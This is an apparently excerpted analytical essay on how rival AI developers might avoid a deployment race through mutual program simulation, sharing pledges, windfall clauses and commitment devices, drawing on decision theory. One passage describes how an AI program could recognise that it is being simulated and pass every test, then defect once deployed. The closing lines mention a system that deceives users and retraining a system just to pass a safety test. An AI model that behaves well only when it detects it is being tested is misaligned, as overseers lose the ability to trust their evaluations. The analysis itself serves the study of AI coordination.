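The approach fails with three developers if each program simply simulates both rivals unless it Waits outright, because the simulations multiply faster than they stop. When ε is 0.05, each run starts an average of 1.9 others, so about 613 runs are expected at the tenth level. Cooper and colleagues show that for small ε the process finishes with probability at most ε/(1 − ε), which is about 5% here.

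Simulating one rival is sometimes enough to deter defection. In a three-player prisoner's dilemma, each program can pick a rival at random, simulate it and copy its move. A player that defects then makes the others more likely to defect, and with the payoffs that Cooper and colleagues use, it gains nothing by defecting if ε is at most one third.

This doesn't work if the punishment has to fall on a particular player. Cooper and colleagues describe a game in which player 1 can punish only by moving points from player 2 to player 3, or from player 3 to player 2. If player 1's program simulates player 2 once and finds that it defects, the program can't determine whether player 2 defected first or was punishing player 3, so it can't determine which of them to punish.

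In their solution, the program first determines how deep its simulations will go. It receives a long list of random numbers between 0 and 1, and counts how many come before the first number below ε. If ε is 0.05 and the list begins 0.62, 0.31, 0.88, 0.02, three numbers come before 0.02, so the program simulates three imaginary rounds. For the first round, it runs everyone's program, including its own, on the list starting from 0.02, and each acts immediately. For the second, it runs them on the list starting from 0.88, and for the third, on the list starting from 0.31. Every simulation stops at the same number, so the process always ends. The program can then respond to the whole history, which allows strategies like grim trigger.

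Many of these simulations are duplicates. For small ε, the expected run time is infinite unless the programs store and reuse the results. If they do, the run time grows at a manageable rate as ε shrinks.

If all the programs receive the same public list of random numbers, they all simulate the same repeated game. Cooper and colleagues prove that the programs can then sustain any achievable outcome that gives each player more than the others could hold it down to, a kind of result game theorists call a folk theorem. In the example race, a developer can always get 15 by Rushing, and its rival can hold it to 15 by Rushing too. The programs can therefore sustain the outcome in which each developer gets 45, but they can also sustain many lopsided ones.

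The developers would have to agree on where the public numbers come from and how to use them. Oesterheld told Filan that if the developers chose slightly different values of ε, the programs would still halt but would no longer exactly match a repeated game. The programs also have to punish the use of private random numbers as a deviation, because otherwise a player could pass off a defection as the result of a private coin toss.

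### What simulation cannot do without shared randomness

Without a public list of random numbers, each program has to supply its own to the programs it simulates. Two programs may then simulate quite different histories, and neither is guaranteed to match what the third player actually does.

Cooper and colleagues illustrate the problem with three pirates who have 30 gold pieces. If all three cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate can defect and run off with 14, leaving nothing for those who cooperate. If all three defect, only the first two get away with any gold. A pirate can also hire a lawyer. One lawyer can't stop a defector, but if two pirates hire lawyers, everyone gets 9.

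Suppose pirate 1's program uses private random numbers to defect with probability 3/4. Each of the other two programs detects this in simulation with probability at most 3/4, independently of the other, so both hire lawyers at most 9/16 of the time. Pirate 1 still averages 10.75 pieces, or about 10.66 if the others punish by defecting instead. Both averages are higher than the 10 pieces it would have got by cooperating. If the random numbers came from a public list, the other two programs could detect the same defection and hire lawyers together.

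Cooper and colleagues prove that this weakness extends beyond the ε-grounded design. Without shared randomness, no programs that rely only on simulation can keep all three pirates cooperating in equilibrium, assuming they can't punish a rival by deliberately running forever.

Private random numbers are enough in games where each player's action changes everyone's payoff by a fixed amount, whatever the others do. The example race is one of these games, since Rushing always adds 3 points to a developer's own payoff and takes 33 from its rival's, but this is only because of the numbers chosen for the example. A race where two developers had to act together to stop a third would be more like the pirates' game.

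### An agent that may be inside the simulation

So far each side has run its own simulations. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) considers a shared device that simulates the whole encounter and shows both AI agents the result before they act. If the device runs only one simulation, both agents still Rush, because agents that have watched it know that they are real and that their rival can no longer respond to what they do.

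In the recursive version, the simulated agents also have a device that shows them another simulation, and so on. Each time, there is a small chance, say 1%, that the device doesn't run, and the agents at that level have to act without seeing a simulation. An agent that has watched 40 nested simulations can't tell whether it is real or whether other agents are watching it. It cares only about real-world payoffs, but its actions in a simulation can affect them.

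In the example race, suppose both agents follow grim trigger, so that each Waits unless it has seen its rival Rush in a simulation. An agent that has seen only Waiting has a 1% chance of being real. If it is real and Rushes, it gets 48. If it is simulated and Rushes, the agents watching it Rush too, as do the agents watching them, up to the real agents, who get 15 each. Rushing therefore has an expected payoff of 0.01 × 48 + 0.99 × 15 = 15.33, compared with 45 for Waiting. Waiting is at least as good as Rushing if the agent's chance of being in a simulation is at least 1/11, or about 9%.

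Kovarik and colleagues prove that this set-up is equivalent to an infinitely repeated game in which later rounds count for less. The deepest simulation corresponds to the first round. Any pair of strategies has the same expected payoffs in both games, so the folk theorem for repeated games applies here, including with more than two players. The theorem also allows unfair outcomes. For example, grim trigger could force one agent to tolerate the other's Rushing whenever the number of simulations is divisible by 10.

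The argument for Waiting doesn't depend on the dispute between causal and logical decision theory, which is an advantage over the case of the psychological twins. A causal decision theorist can accept the argument because what a simulated agent does causally affects what the real agents see and then do.

Real computers can't run simulations of unlimited depth, which creates a difficulty. Suppose both agents know that the device never runs more than 100 simulations. An agent that has seen 100 knows it is real, so it Rushes. An agent that has seen 99 knows that any agents watching it will Rush anyway, so it Rushes too. The same reasoning applies at every level down to the first, so the agents have to be unsure where the limit is. Kovarik and colleagues imagine a person who has to pull a lever for every new simulation and who gets fed up and quits at some unpredictable point.

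### When only one side can simulate

*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can pay to simulate the other. In its main example, Alice has $100,000 and is considering letting a company's AI system manage it. If the company is honest, they split a $50,000 profit equally. If it cheats, it takes all $150,000. Alice expects it to cheat, so she keeps her money in the bank and neither of them gains anything.

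If the company shares enough of its code for Alice to simulate the system for $7,000, there is an equilibrium in which the company cheats only 7% of the time. Alice simulates the system five times out of six and otherwise trusts it without checking. Cheating earns the company $150,000 one time in six, for an average of $25,000, the same as being honest. Each simulation saves Alice an average of $7,000, exactly what it costs, by avoiding a 7% chance of losing $100,000. On average, Alice gains $16,250 and the company gains $25,000. The equilibrium in which Alice walks away still exists.

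Alice simulates five times out of six because that rate removes the company's incentive to cheat, so she wouldn't simulate more often if simulation became cheaper. If the cost fell to $3,500, the company would cheat 3.5% of the time instead of 7%.

Kovařík and colleagues show that simulation lets both players do better in a broad class of games like this one, where the only obstacle to cooperation is that the simulator can't trust the other player. In other games it does harm. If one player's gain is always the other's loss, only the simulator benefits. If cooperation depends on the simulated player being able to keep something private, both can end up worse off. Simulation can also hurt the simulator alone. In chicken, a driver who can predict the other's move will swerve if the other drives straight, so the other driver, knowing this, drives straight.

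Spending resources to simulate a rival would be useless in the example race, because the simulator in this model then chooses its own best response. Rushing gives A 3 more points whatever B does, so nothing A learned would change its decision. If A got 50 points instead of 45 when both Wait, it would want to Wait with a rival that Waits, and simulation could reassure it that B will. With the original payoffs, A needs both simulation and a program that commits it to copying B's simulated choice.

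One-sided simulation has the advantage that it can't cause an endless chain of simulations, so the simulator can run it more than once. Cooper and colleagues describe a game in which player 1 can keep $3 or send it to player 2, which doubles it to $6. Player 2 then either keeps all $6 or returns $4. Suppose player 1 sends the money only if a simulation shows player 2 returning $4. If player 2 keeps everything at random a quarter of the time, it averages $2.25, compared with $2 if it always returns $4. If player 1 instead runs two independent simulations and requires both to show player 2 returning $4, player 2 averages only about $1.69 with the same strategy.

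### Simulating a decision that lies in the future

If both developers' programs decide on the same day, each can simulate the other using that day's real inputs. Suppose instead that A's program decides in March and B's in October. B's program won't need to simulate A's, because it can look up what A did. But in March, A's program has to simulate a decision that depends on safety results and news that don't exist yet. It has to invent these inputs and feed them to B's program, along with a record that A Waited. The simulation then shows what B's program would do in October if the invented inputs turned out to be right.

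If B's program takes just 20 yes-or-no facts as input, there are over a million possible Octobers. A could test a random sample, but if B's program Rushes in 1% of cases, 100 random tests have about a 37% chance of missing every such case. More tests would help only if the Octobers A imagines include the kind in which B's program Rushes.

B's program might also recognise that it is in a test. For example, it could look for a news report dated October and digitally signed by a newspaper. Only the newspaper can produce that signature, so A can't include a valid one in its simulation in March. If B's program Waits when the signature is missing and Rushes when it is present, it will pass every test and then Rush in October. Someone reading the code might spot this trick, but in a large neural network it could be very hard to find. Kovařík and colleagues assume that the simulated AI system either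 can't tell that it is being simulated or can't act on that knowledge, and they need a similar assumption for joint simulation.

Simulations don't have to be perfect, though. In the joint simulation with a 1% refusal rate, the odds that an agent is in a simulation are 99 to 1 before it looks for clues. If it can recognise 99.8% of simulations and finds no clues, there is still about a 17% chance that it is in one, which is above the 9% needed to make Waiting worthwhile in the example race. This works only if the mistakes in the simulations are occasional and unrelated, because a flaw they all shared, such as a missing signature, would let the agent recognise every one of them.

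Kovarik and colleagues argue that some simple agents can't tell a simulation from the real run. They imagine Alice and Bob each submitting a program to a trusted third party, Cecile, who will donate up to $100,000 on behalf of each of them. The programs receive only a list of numbers from earlier simulations and return an amount to donate. As long as Cecile's computer is secure, neither program can tell which run is real. If the programs instead had to log in to Alice's and Bob's bank accounts to make the donations, Cecile would have to build a convincing replica of each bank's website to simulate them.

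A program that decides whether to deploy an AI system could be almost as simple as Alice's and Bob's if it received only a few test scores and a record of what the rival had done. It would be fairly easy to simulate, but both developers would have to trust whoever supplied the scores. If the AI system itself made the decision, with access to the internet and its developer's internal messages, building a convincing simulation would be much harder. The simulation would also require a working copy of the system, which few developers would give a competitor. Kovarik and colleagues suggest that a trusted third party could run the simulation, or that the two sides could run it together using cryptography.

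## A pledge by the winner to share with rivals who held back

Tamsin Leake, co-founder and head of research at Orthogonal, which works on the theory of AI agents, proposed a bargain between two chief executives, Alice and Bob. The winner of the race shares the future with the loser if the loser would have done the same. The winner's superintelligence judges the loser after the race, so neither developer has to give the other a working copy of its system during the race, which few would do.

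### The procedure and its safeguard

Alice and Bob would each like more time to get their system aligned, but each fears that the other would use that time to win. Leake tells each of them to do two things:

1. Slow down the company's work on more capable systems.
2. After winning with an aligned superintelligence, tell it to pursue a mixture of both people's values.

The weights in the mixture depend partly on how often each developer would have launched an aligned superintelligence, across all the ways the race could have gone. In the example race, each developer does so 45% of the time if both Wait, so their values would get equal weight. The weights also depend on the probability that both would have followed the procedure. If Alice's system put that probability at 60%, Bob's share would, on the simplest reading, fall from 50% to 30%. The weights must also be set so that Bob can't increase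 his share by threatening to do damage.

The safeguard is that Bob can't fool Alice's superintelligence about whether he would have shared. Leake accepts that its estimate might be somewhat too high or too low, but Bob's best way to get a share is still to be willing to share if he wins. Alice is in the same position with Bob's future system.

Once Alice has won, nobody checks whether she keeps her pledge. Her reason to share is that, had she lost, Bob's system would have checked whether she would share if she won. This remains a reason after the race under logical decision theory but not under causal decision theory, so it is unclear whether a real winner would share. Leake insists that Bob's incentive to hold back before anyone has won is straightforward. Racing would make him slightly more likely to win, but it would also make catastrophe more likely and lose him his share of the future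 if Alice won.

Leake has applied similar reasoning to people who hope to get rich from AI before a superintelligence arrives. She expects their money to be useless afterwards, and thinks they would gain more from such bargains with an aligned superintelligence if they did not help OpenAI reduce the chance of a good outcome.

### A toy model of the pledge

In the main reply on the forum LessWrong, a commenter agrees that Alice and Bob both have something to gain and that conditional commitments could help, but doubts that following the procedure is each person's best choice. The commenter gives a toy model in which control of the whole future is worth 1 to the person whose values it serves and 0 to the other. If both speed up, neither ends up with an aligned system. Otherwise one of them certainly does, and that person decides how to divide the future. Someone who speeds up alone wins 80%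 of the time.

If the winner always keeps everything, the expected payoffs are:

| Actions | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Neither speeds up | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Only Alice speeds up | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Only Bob speeds up | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Both speed up | 0 | 0 |

As the commenter understands the procedure, Alice doesn't speed up, and if she wins, she gives Bob half as long as he didn't speed up either. If he did, he gets nothing. The reply objects that other arrangements could be just as stable, such as one where Alice speeds up and Bob settles for 0.2 because the alternative is 0. It also objects that neither of them can bind themselves before winning to share afterwards, so an intention to share isn't credible.

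Under the model's numbers, two people following the procedure are not in a Nash equilibrium, although the commenter guesses that the proposal claims they are. If Alice follows the procedure and Bob speeds up, he wins 80% of the time and keeps everything, so he gets 0.8 on average. If he follows the procedure too, he gets 0.5. Alice can punish him only in the 20% of cases where she wins, and refusing him half the future in those cases reduces his average by only 0.1.

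### The pledge in the example race

The example race has the same problem. Neither Leake nor the commenter analysed that race, and the figures here follow only from its invented payoffs.

Suppose first that the value of a share is proportional to its size, so half the prize is worth 50 points. If both developers Wait and the winner splits the prize, each gets an average of 0.9 × 50 = 45 points. They would average 45 without sharing too, because a 50% chance of 100 points is worth the same on average as a certain 50. If A Rushes while B Waits, A has a 48% chance of winning safely and keeping all 100 points, so it averages 48. B has a 12% chance of winning safely, in which case B's superintelligence discovers that A Rushed and gives A nothing. But A would have got nothing in those cases without the pledge either, so the pledge doesn't make Rushing any worse for A. A still gains 3 points by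 Rushing, so the pledge fails to deter it.

The pledge fails even if the superintelligence can judge the developers' characters perfectly. Changing the split doesn't help either, because when both developers Wait, they have an average of 90 points to divide and can't both get more than 45.

Now suppose A values half the prize at a fraction h of the whole. Waiting and sharing gives A 90h points, while Rushing alone still gives it 48, so Waiting is better if h is greater than 48/90, or about 0.53. This is only slightly above one half, so fairly mild diminishing returns, where each extra part of the prize is worth less than the one before, are enough to make Waiting better.

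| How A values a share of the prize | Value of half (h) | Both Wait and share | A Rushes alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to its size | 0.50 | 45 | 48 |
| At the threshold | 0.53 | 48 | 48 |
| By its square root | 0.71 | 63.6 | 48 |
| By its logarithm, from 1 unit to 10,000 | 0.92 | 83.2 | 48 |

Someone who mainly wants a long, comfortable life and safety for their family and country might get nearly all of that from half of a vastly richer world, so they should Wait if they trust the pledge. Someone who wants to fill as much of the universe as possible with happy people might value half the universe exactly half as much as the whole, and would Rush.

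Leake claims that the situation is unlike a prisoner's dilemma because racing gives each side less of what it wants. In the example race, this is true if h is above 0.53 and the rival Waits and shares. If the rival Rushes, the pledge doesn't change the payoffs, which are 12 for Waiting and 15 for Rushing, so both sides Rushing is still an equilibrium.

If A Waits, the safeguard does give it a reason to be sincere about sharing whenever h is above one half. If A would keep everything after winning and B's superintelligence detects this, A gets 45, compared with 90h if it had meant to share. But h must be slightly higher than one half to make A Wait in the first place.

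Leake concedes that Alice has no incentive to slow down if she is very certain that her superintelligence will be aligned however fast she goes, because Bob then has little to offer her. But Leake doubts that Alice should be so confident when many qualified alignment researchers keep telling her she might be wrong. Leake may also be conceding too much. If A were certain that neither developer's system could cause a catastrophe, Rushing alone would give it an 80% chance of everything, and Waiting would give it half for sure. A would still prefer to Wait if it valued half at more than 80% of the whole. Half is worth well over 80% of the whole under the table's logarithm, but less than 80% under its square root.

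### When the two sides want different things

Gains from trade can also make half the prize worth more than half. Suppose the prize has two parts, the resources near Earth and those far away. A places 70% of the value on the near part and 30% on the far part, and B does the reverse. If each gets the part it prefers, each gets 70% of the whole prize's value to it. Waiting is then worth 0.9 × 70 = 63 points, well above 48, even without diminishing returns. A superintelligence that pursued a mixture of both sides' values, as in the proposal, could look for trades like this.

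The split can be unequal. If A values resources in proportion to their amount and B in proportion to the square root of that amount, they could agree that A gets 55% and B gets 45%. A then expects 49.5 points from Waiting and B about 60.4, so both prefer Waiting to Rushing alone. Leake also suggests a simpler instruction that allows such a deal, which is to set the weights however best encourages the other side to cooperate, without making threats.

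Hatred between the two sides has the opposite effect. Another commenter on LessWrong suspected that people often rank winning first, the enemy losing second and compromise last, and gave acute xenophobia as an example. If A valued half the world at only 40% of the whole because B had the other half, Waiting and sharing would be worth 36 points, so the pledge would make Waiting less attractive. This seems a bigger danger between hostile states than between two companies in the same city.

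### Watching the next AI system

One commenter proposed a version with "less superintelligence and less LDT" (logical decision theory). The leader secretly builds a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to overcome any rival, but doesn't use it yet. It waits for the next AI system to appear and watches what that system chooses to turn itself into. Presumably the leader shares only if the newcomer turns itself into a system that would share. The leader therefore observes what a rival does instead of judging what it would have done.

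A newcomer that is sure it is first has no reason to worry about being watched. If it thinks a hidden leader exists with probability q, trying to take everything succeeds with probability 1 − q. If it becomes a system that shares, it gets half whether or not anyone is ahead. When value is proportional to the amount it gets, it should share if q is above 50%. When value grows with the square root of that amount, it should share if q is above about 29%.

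This version is weaker than the original at preventing early deployment. The leader must already have a very powerful system before it can watch anyone, and may have Rushed to get that system. The test also covers what the newcomer does after it exists, and a developer that Rushed could still build a system that shares.

### Binding whoever wins

Both versions leave a developer free to Rush, win and keep everything. An agreement made before anyone knows who will win could bind that developer too. The best-known proposal, *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020), asks AI companies to commit in advance to donating a significant part of any extremely large profits from transformative AI. In a talk of the same name, O'Keefe said that the commitment would in theory be legally binding, and that companies should make it before any of them comes close to such profits.

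In the example race, suppose the winner must give the loser a fraction s of the prize, even if the winner Rushed. The value of a share is again proportional to its size.

| Actions | A's payoff | A's payoff if s is one half |
|---|---|---|
| Both Wait | 45 | 45 |
| A Rushes, B Waits | 48 − 36s | 30 |
| A Waits, B Rushes | 12 + 36s | 30 |
| Both Rush | 15 | 15 |

If s is above 1/12, or about 8%, A does better by Waiting whatever B does. Unlike the pledge to share only with rivals who held back, a binding agreement takes something from a developer that Rushes and wins. If the winner has to hand over half, Waiting is still better for A as long as enforcement succeeds more than one time in six.

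Donations to good causes have a weaker effect than payments to the loser, because the loser benefits only as far as it cares about those causes. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) studies this effect with a race model from a 2016 paper by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. Each company has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1, which is its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. Safety work slows a company down, so its score is c − s, and the company with the highest score wins. A number e, called enmity, measures how bad a company considers a rival's win to be, from 0 (as good as winning itself) to 1 (as bad as a disaster).

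Suppose each company knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the runner-up can overtake only by choosing a level more than Δ below that, which gives it a payoff of about s − Δ. If it stays behind, it gets (1 − e)s, where e is its enmity towards the leader. The leader can therefore raise its safety only until the two payoffs are equal, at s = Δ/e. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, safety is 0.2, so there is an 80% chance of disaster.

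Now suppose both companies have pledged 80% of the prize to causes, and value each dollar spent on those causes at 75% of a dollar they keep. Losing is no longer as bad as disaster, because most of the prize goes to something the loser cares about. By Bova and colleagues' formula, effective enmity falls from 1 to 0.25, and the leader's safety rises from 0.2 to 0.8. The leader's expected payoff rises from 0.2 to 0.64, even though it gives most of the prize away, and the runner-up's rises from 0 to 0.48. If the companies cared nothing for the causes, the pledge would leave safety at 0.2, so the choice of causes matters as well as the size of the pledge.

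A company might prefer to stay out while its rivals sign the pledge. Bova and colleagues avoid this by having the pledge take effect only when every competitor has signed. In their model, companies gain more from signing when the race is more dangerous, and they rarely want to withdraw after learning who is ahead. The model doesn't show whether the winner would pay, and a company with that much power might be able to disrupt legal proceedings against it.

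### Agreeing while the odds are uncertain

Risk-averse rivals have a reason to share even if sharing does not make anyone safer. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) examines deals that people might make before AGI (artificial general intelligence) transforms the economy. In its main example, the United States and China each have a 50% chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. Each side cares about the logarithm of its resources, so going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000.

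Half the time a side gets 10,000 units, which has a base-10 logarithm of 4, and half the time it gets 1 unit, which has a logarithm of 0. The average is 2, the logarithm of 100. Each side would therefore accept 100 units for certain instead of the gamble, and an even split would give it 5,000. Together the two sides need only 200 units to accept a deal, which leaves a surplus of 9,800. If they valued resources in proportion to the amount, the gamble would be worth 5,000.5 units to each, and they would gain nothing from splitting. The logarithm is therefore as important to the result here as diminishing returns are in the example race.

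As one side pulls ahead, it demands more and there is less surplus to divide:

| US chance of winning | Surplus, in units |
|---|---|
| 50% | 9,800 |
| 90% | 6,016 |
| 95% | 3,688 |
| 99% | 879 |

Both sides still prefer an even split to the gamble if the United States' chance of winning is between about 8% and 92%. If its chance were 99%, the United States would want at least 91% of everything.

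Forethought concludes that the two sides should make a deal as early as possible. Suppose the odds are even today, and both sides know they will be 90 to 10 next month but not which side will be ahead. Waiting a month would then reduce the surplus from 9,800 units to 6,016 in either case. The surplus shrinks on average from any starting odds, provided both sides share the same information and update on it rationally. A side that is already ahead may still want to wait, because its bargaining position tends to improve with time. The other side can compensate by offering it a larger share now.

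In this example one side always wins and nobody dies, so the deal works only as insurance and doesn't by itself give anyone a reason to delay deployment. To do that, it would have to bind a winner that Rushed, as in the example race, or pay only rivals that held back. Forethought considers resource-sharing between great powers the most promising kind of early deal but the hardest to achieve, since no higher authority could enforce it. Companies could turn to courts, but they would be promising income that doesn't exist yet, and in most common-law countries people generally can't assign rights to income from a contract that nobody has signed.

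Early deals also force people to decide before they understand what they are giving up. In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth, and most people quickly sold theirs to a few insiders for trivial sums. As a safeguard, Forethought considers capping the share of their future resources that people can commit, perhaps at 10%. That would still allow the 1/12 needed in the example race.

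A deal could also cover only the next 20 years. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because its signatories didn't know how valuable Antarctica's resources would turn out to be. With AI, an expiry date could restart the race, since each side would want to be as strong as possible when they renegotiate.

Winners could promise much less than a share of the prize. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They admit that such a promise is hard to make credible if everyone is certain that the United States will get overwhelming power. But a rival may doubt that AI can provide such power, or that the United States would get it or abuse it, and so might need only a little more reassurance to refrain from a preventive attack.

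In the example race, suppose both developers credibly promise this kind of restraint, and keeping the promise doesn't reduce the winner's payoff. If surviving as a loser is worth more than 1/11 (about 9%) of the prize, each developer does better by Waiting, whatever the other does. A state that values its independence would probably rate survival much higher than that.

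## Whether the commitment outlasts the race

Suppose A pledged half the prize to B, both Waited, and A's system came first and turned out safe. A now controls the whole prize. If the value of resources to A is proportional to their square root, keeping everything is worth 100 points to A and keeping half is worth 71. Because B lost the race, it can no longer reward A for sharing or punish it for refusing.

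Concern for its reputation is unlikely to restrain the winner of the race. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* points out that when stakes rise over time, most agents would rather be honest while the stakes are low, whatever they mean to do later. A record of honesty is therefore weak evidence of how a winner will behave. A winner that could wipe out its rivals also has few future dealings in which a good reputation would help it. One commenter on the essay was more hopeful, suggesting that parties could use their early dealings to steer towards a world in which many small decisions settle the important questions, so that honesty would remain in their interest.

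A might share simply because it thinks breaking a promise is wrong and cares more about that than about the 29 points. Otherwise, whether it has a reason to share depends on decision theory.

### Paying after the rescue

The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a driver who finds a traveller dying in the desert and offers her a lift to the city if she will withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. The driver can't enforce the deal, but can detect lies with 99% accuracy. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) treat dying as equivalent to losing $1,000,000 and ask whether the traveller should pay once she reaches the city.

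Under causal decision theory she should refuse, because paying now would only make her $1,000 poorer. She should also refuse under evidential decision theory, the view that one should choose the act one would be most glad to learn one had chosen. That view favours cooperation between psychological twins, since one twin's cooperation is evidence that the other will cooperate too. But the traveller already knows that she is safe, so learning that she had paid would tell her only that she had lost $1,000. A traveller who can foresee her own refusal can't honestly promise to pay, so the driver will probably leave her behind.

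Yudkowsky and Soares propose functional decision theory, a member of the logical family. An agent that follows it pays the driver, because the driver's prediction depends on the same decision procedure as the agent's choice. If the driver misjudges 1% of travellers of each kind, those who would pay lose $10,990 on average and those who would refuse lose $990,000. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) gives an example with a worse judge of character, who rescues 30% of those who would refuse, and they still lose $700,000 on average. At these stakes, being willing to pay is worthwhile if it raises the chance of a lift by as little as a tenth of a percentage point.

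Many people feel that the traveller should pay, though gratitude may be part of the reason. Yudkowsky and Soares compare her to someone facing Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, who can see that the million dollars is already there. The usual view is that this person should take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the two problems are equivalent, and that intuitions that differ between them deserve little trust.

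They also argue that a correct decision theory should endorse its own use. A causal decision theorist who could rewrite her own mind would stop using the theory for future problems of this kind, but keep using it for any already under way. Some causal decision theorists accept this inconsistency as rational. A developer that reasoned this way would bind itself in January if its rival were going to inspect it in February, but would see no reason to if the rival had already inspected it.

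To use functional decision theory, an agent has to work out what would have happened if a mathematical function had given a different output, which is like asking what would follow if 6288 + 1048 were not 7336. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody has a satisfactory account of such reasoning, and call this the theory's main drawback compared with causal decision theory.

### Paying for something that never happened

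Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* describes a harder case. Omega, an honest being that can predict people's decisions, tosses a fair coin. On heads, Omega gives you $10,000 only if it predicts that you would have paid it $100 on tails. The coin lands tails, and Omega asks for the $100, though paying will gain you nothing now or later.

Before the toss, being someone who pays had an expected value of $4,950 (half of $10,000 minus half of $100). Updateless decision theory, another logical decision theory, recommends the policy that looked best before the toss, which is to pay. According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, causal and evidential decision theory both recommend refusing. It describes the answer of timeless decision theory, another logical theory, as seemingly undefined, though Yudkowsky has argued for paying if Omega will return with the same offer.

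| Situation | Causal | Evidential | Updateless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological twins in a prisoner's dilemma | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| The traveller in the city | Refuse | Refuse | Pay |
| Omega's request after tails | Refuse | Refuse | Pay |
| A winner that pledged to share | Keep everything | Keep everything | Share, if the rival would have |

The last row assumes that the winner values half the prize at more than half of the whole.

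A commenter on Nesov's post objected that one can just as easily imagine a being that gives $10,000 to people who would have refused Omega. On those figures, refusing would be the better policy for someone who expected to meet this second being with a probability above about 33%, and Omega otherwise. Others replied that once Omega has appeared, the second being is still almost certainly imaginary. The exchange shows that an updateless agent's choice depends on what it believed at the start, and two developers may have started with very different beliefs about each other.

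### Which of the two the pledge resembles

Leake's sharing pledge is closer to counterfactual mugging. B's superintelligence would have rewarded A's willingness to share, but only if B had won. If both developers Wait, then with the square-root values, being willing to share loses A 29 points in the 45% of cases where A wins safely and gains it 71 points in the 45% where B does. A gains 18.6 points on average, but once it has won, sharing only loses it points.

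B's superintelligence would not have to be a perfect judge. If it would always recognise a sincere A, sincerity is the better policy for A if an insincere A would be caught more than 41% of the time.

The pledge would resemble Parfit's case more closely if B had Waited because it correctly foresaw during the race that A would share. A would then have benefited in the actual world, since B's Waiting raised A's expected payoff by 33 points. A winner that would pay the driver but not Omega might share in this case and keep everything in the other case.

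Supporters of the pledge therefore face a tradeoff over when A is judged. A superintelligence could judge A more reliably after the race, but the winner's reason to share would then depend on events that never happened. A's reason is easier to accept if B judges A during the race, but B would have to do so without a superintelligence.

### Links that come true if both sides believe in them

*Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2017) studies how copies of the same agent should act. It formally defines a linking between two agents' decisions as a restriction on the joint decisions they could reach. In the example race, the linking "A and B act alike" rules out two of the four joint decisions. A linking is self-confirming if, when both agents believe it, they reach decisions that make it true.

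Armstrong illustrates the definitions with the prisoner's dilemma. With the payoffs of the example race, his argument runs as follows:

- If both developers believe that they will act alike, each compares 45 points for Waiting with 15 for Rushing. Both Wait, so they do act alike.
- If both believe that they will act differently, each compares 12 points for Waiting with 48 for Rushing. Both Rush, so they act alike after all and the belief is false.

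The belief that they will act alike is therefore self-confirming, unlike the belief that they will act differently. Armstrong adds that causal decision theory can also be seen as accepting a self-confirming linking, roughly that the other agent will maximise its payoff as if the two decisions were independent. If both developers believe this, both Rush and neither is wrong about the other, but each gets 15 points instead of the 45 that believing they will act alike would give.

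An agent that follows Armstrong's theory accepts a self-confirming linking with any agent that would do the same. He thinks it would be foolish to cooperate this way with a causal decision theorist, who would not cooperate in return. He doesn't claim his theory is ideal, and he considers it incomplete until agents who differ have agreed on how to divide the gains.

The sharing pledge depends on a link between what A does if A wins and what B would do if B wins. Only one of these decisions takes effect, and the winner makes it knowing that it has won. If A stops believing in the link then, it keeps everything, and B has no decision left to make in response. Even if the link is self-confirming while both sides believe in it, that doesn't ensure they will keep believing in it.

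### Binding oneself before the rival reads

A causal decision theorist can avoid the problem by making the commitment early enough. If B has submitted DupocBot, A gets 45 points by submitting DupocBot too and 15 by submitting a program that always Rushes. A's choice of program causes the difference, so A needs no unusual decision theory to prefer DupocBot.

This also answers Critch's challenge about two programs that print their answers at the same moment in separate rooms. A causal decision theorist can agree that neither printout affects the other. The developer's only choice came earlier, when it decided which program to submit.

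A traveller in the desert who accepts causal decision theory could do the same by signing an order for her bank to pay the driver on arrival. Nesov mentions a similar contract, under which you would lose $1,000 for refusing Omega, but rules it out by having you learn of the game only after the toss. Developers are better placed because they know about the race before anyone has won it. Developer A could build the pledge to share into its system now, so that B's superintelligence would later find that A had been bound to share.

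All of this fails if A can replace its program after B has read it and irrevocably chosen to Wait. B's proof would still be correct, but about a program that no longer runs. If both developers can switch programs this way, both do, and each gets 15.

An imperfect lock still has some value. If each developer tries to switch, and each lock holds with probability c, each developer gets 15 + 30c points on average. Locks that hold half the time would give each developer 15 points more than locks that never hold.

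The pledge to share needs a much stronger lock, and one that is good enough to make two developers Wait may be useless for making the winner share. A developer gains only 3 points by switching programs during the race. A winner that breaks the pledge gains 29 points if it values resources by their square root, and 50 if it values them in proportion to their amount. The winner also has a superintelligence to help it break the pledge.

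### When the program itself changes

The simplest way to escape a commitment is to retrain or replace the system. To prevent this, a developer would have to freeze the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and stop any other system from taking over its work. A commenter on *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* thinks checking a network could be enough in some situations if the agent commits in advance to using that network, for example through a blockchain, a shared public record that is very hard to alter. The commenter previously thought such a check was pointless because the system could modify itself or create a successor.

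A blockchain could hold money or a digital key and release it only on the recorded network's instructions, but the developer could still run a different network in its own data centre. This would bind the developer only if it needed that money or key to deploy.

Freezing the whole system would also defeat the purpose of Waiting, because if researchers later found that it deceived its users, they couldn't correct it. It would be better to freeze only the small program that decides when to deploy, and to keep working on the system itself. But if that program relied on a safety test that turned out to measure the wrong thing, it would approve a dangerous system, and nobody could change the test. The developer could also retrain the system just to pass the test.

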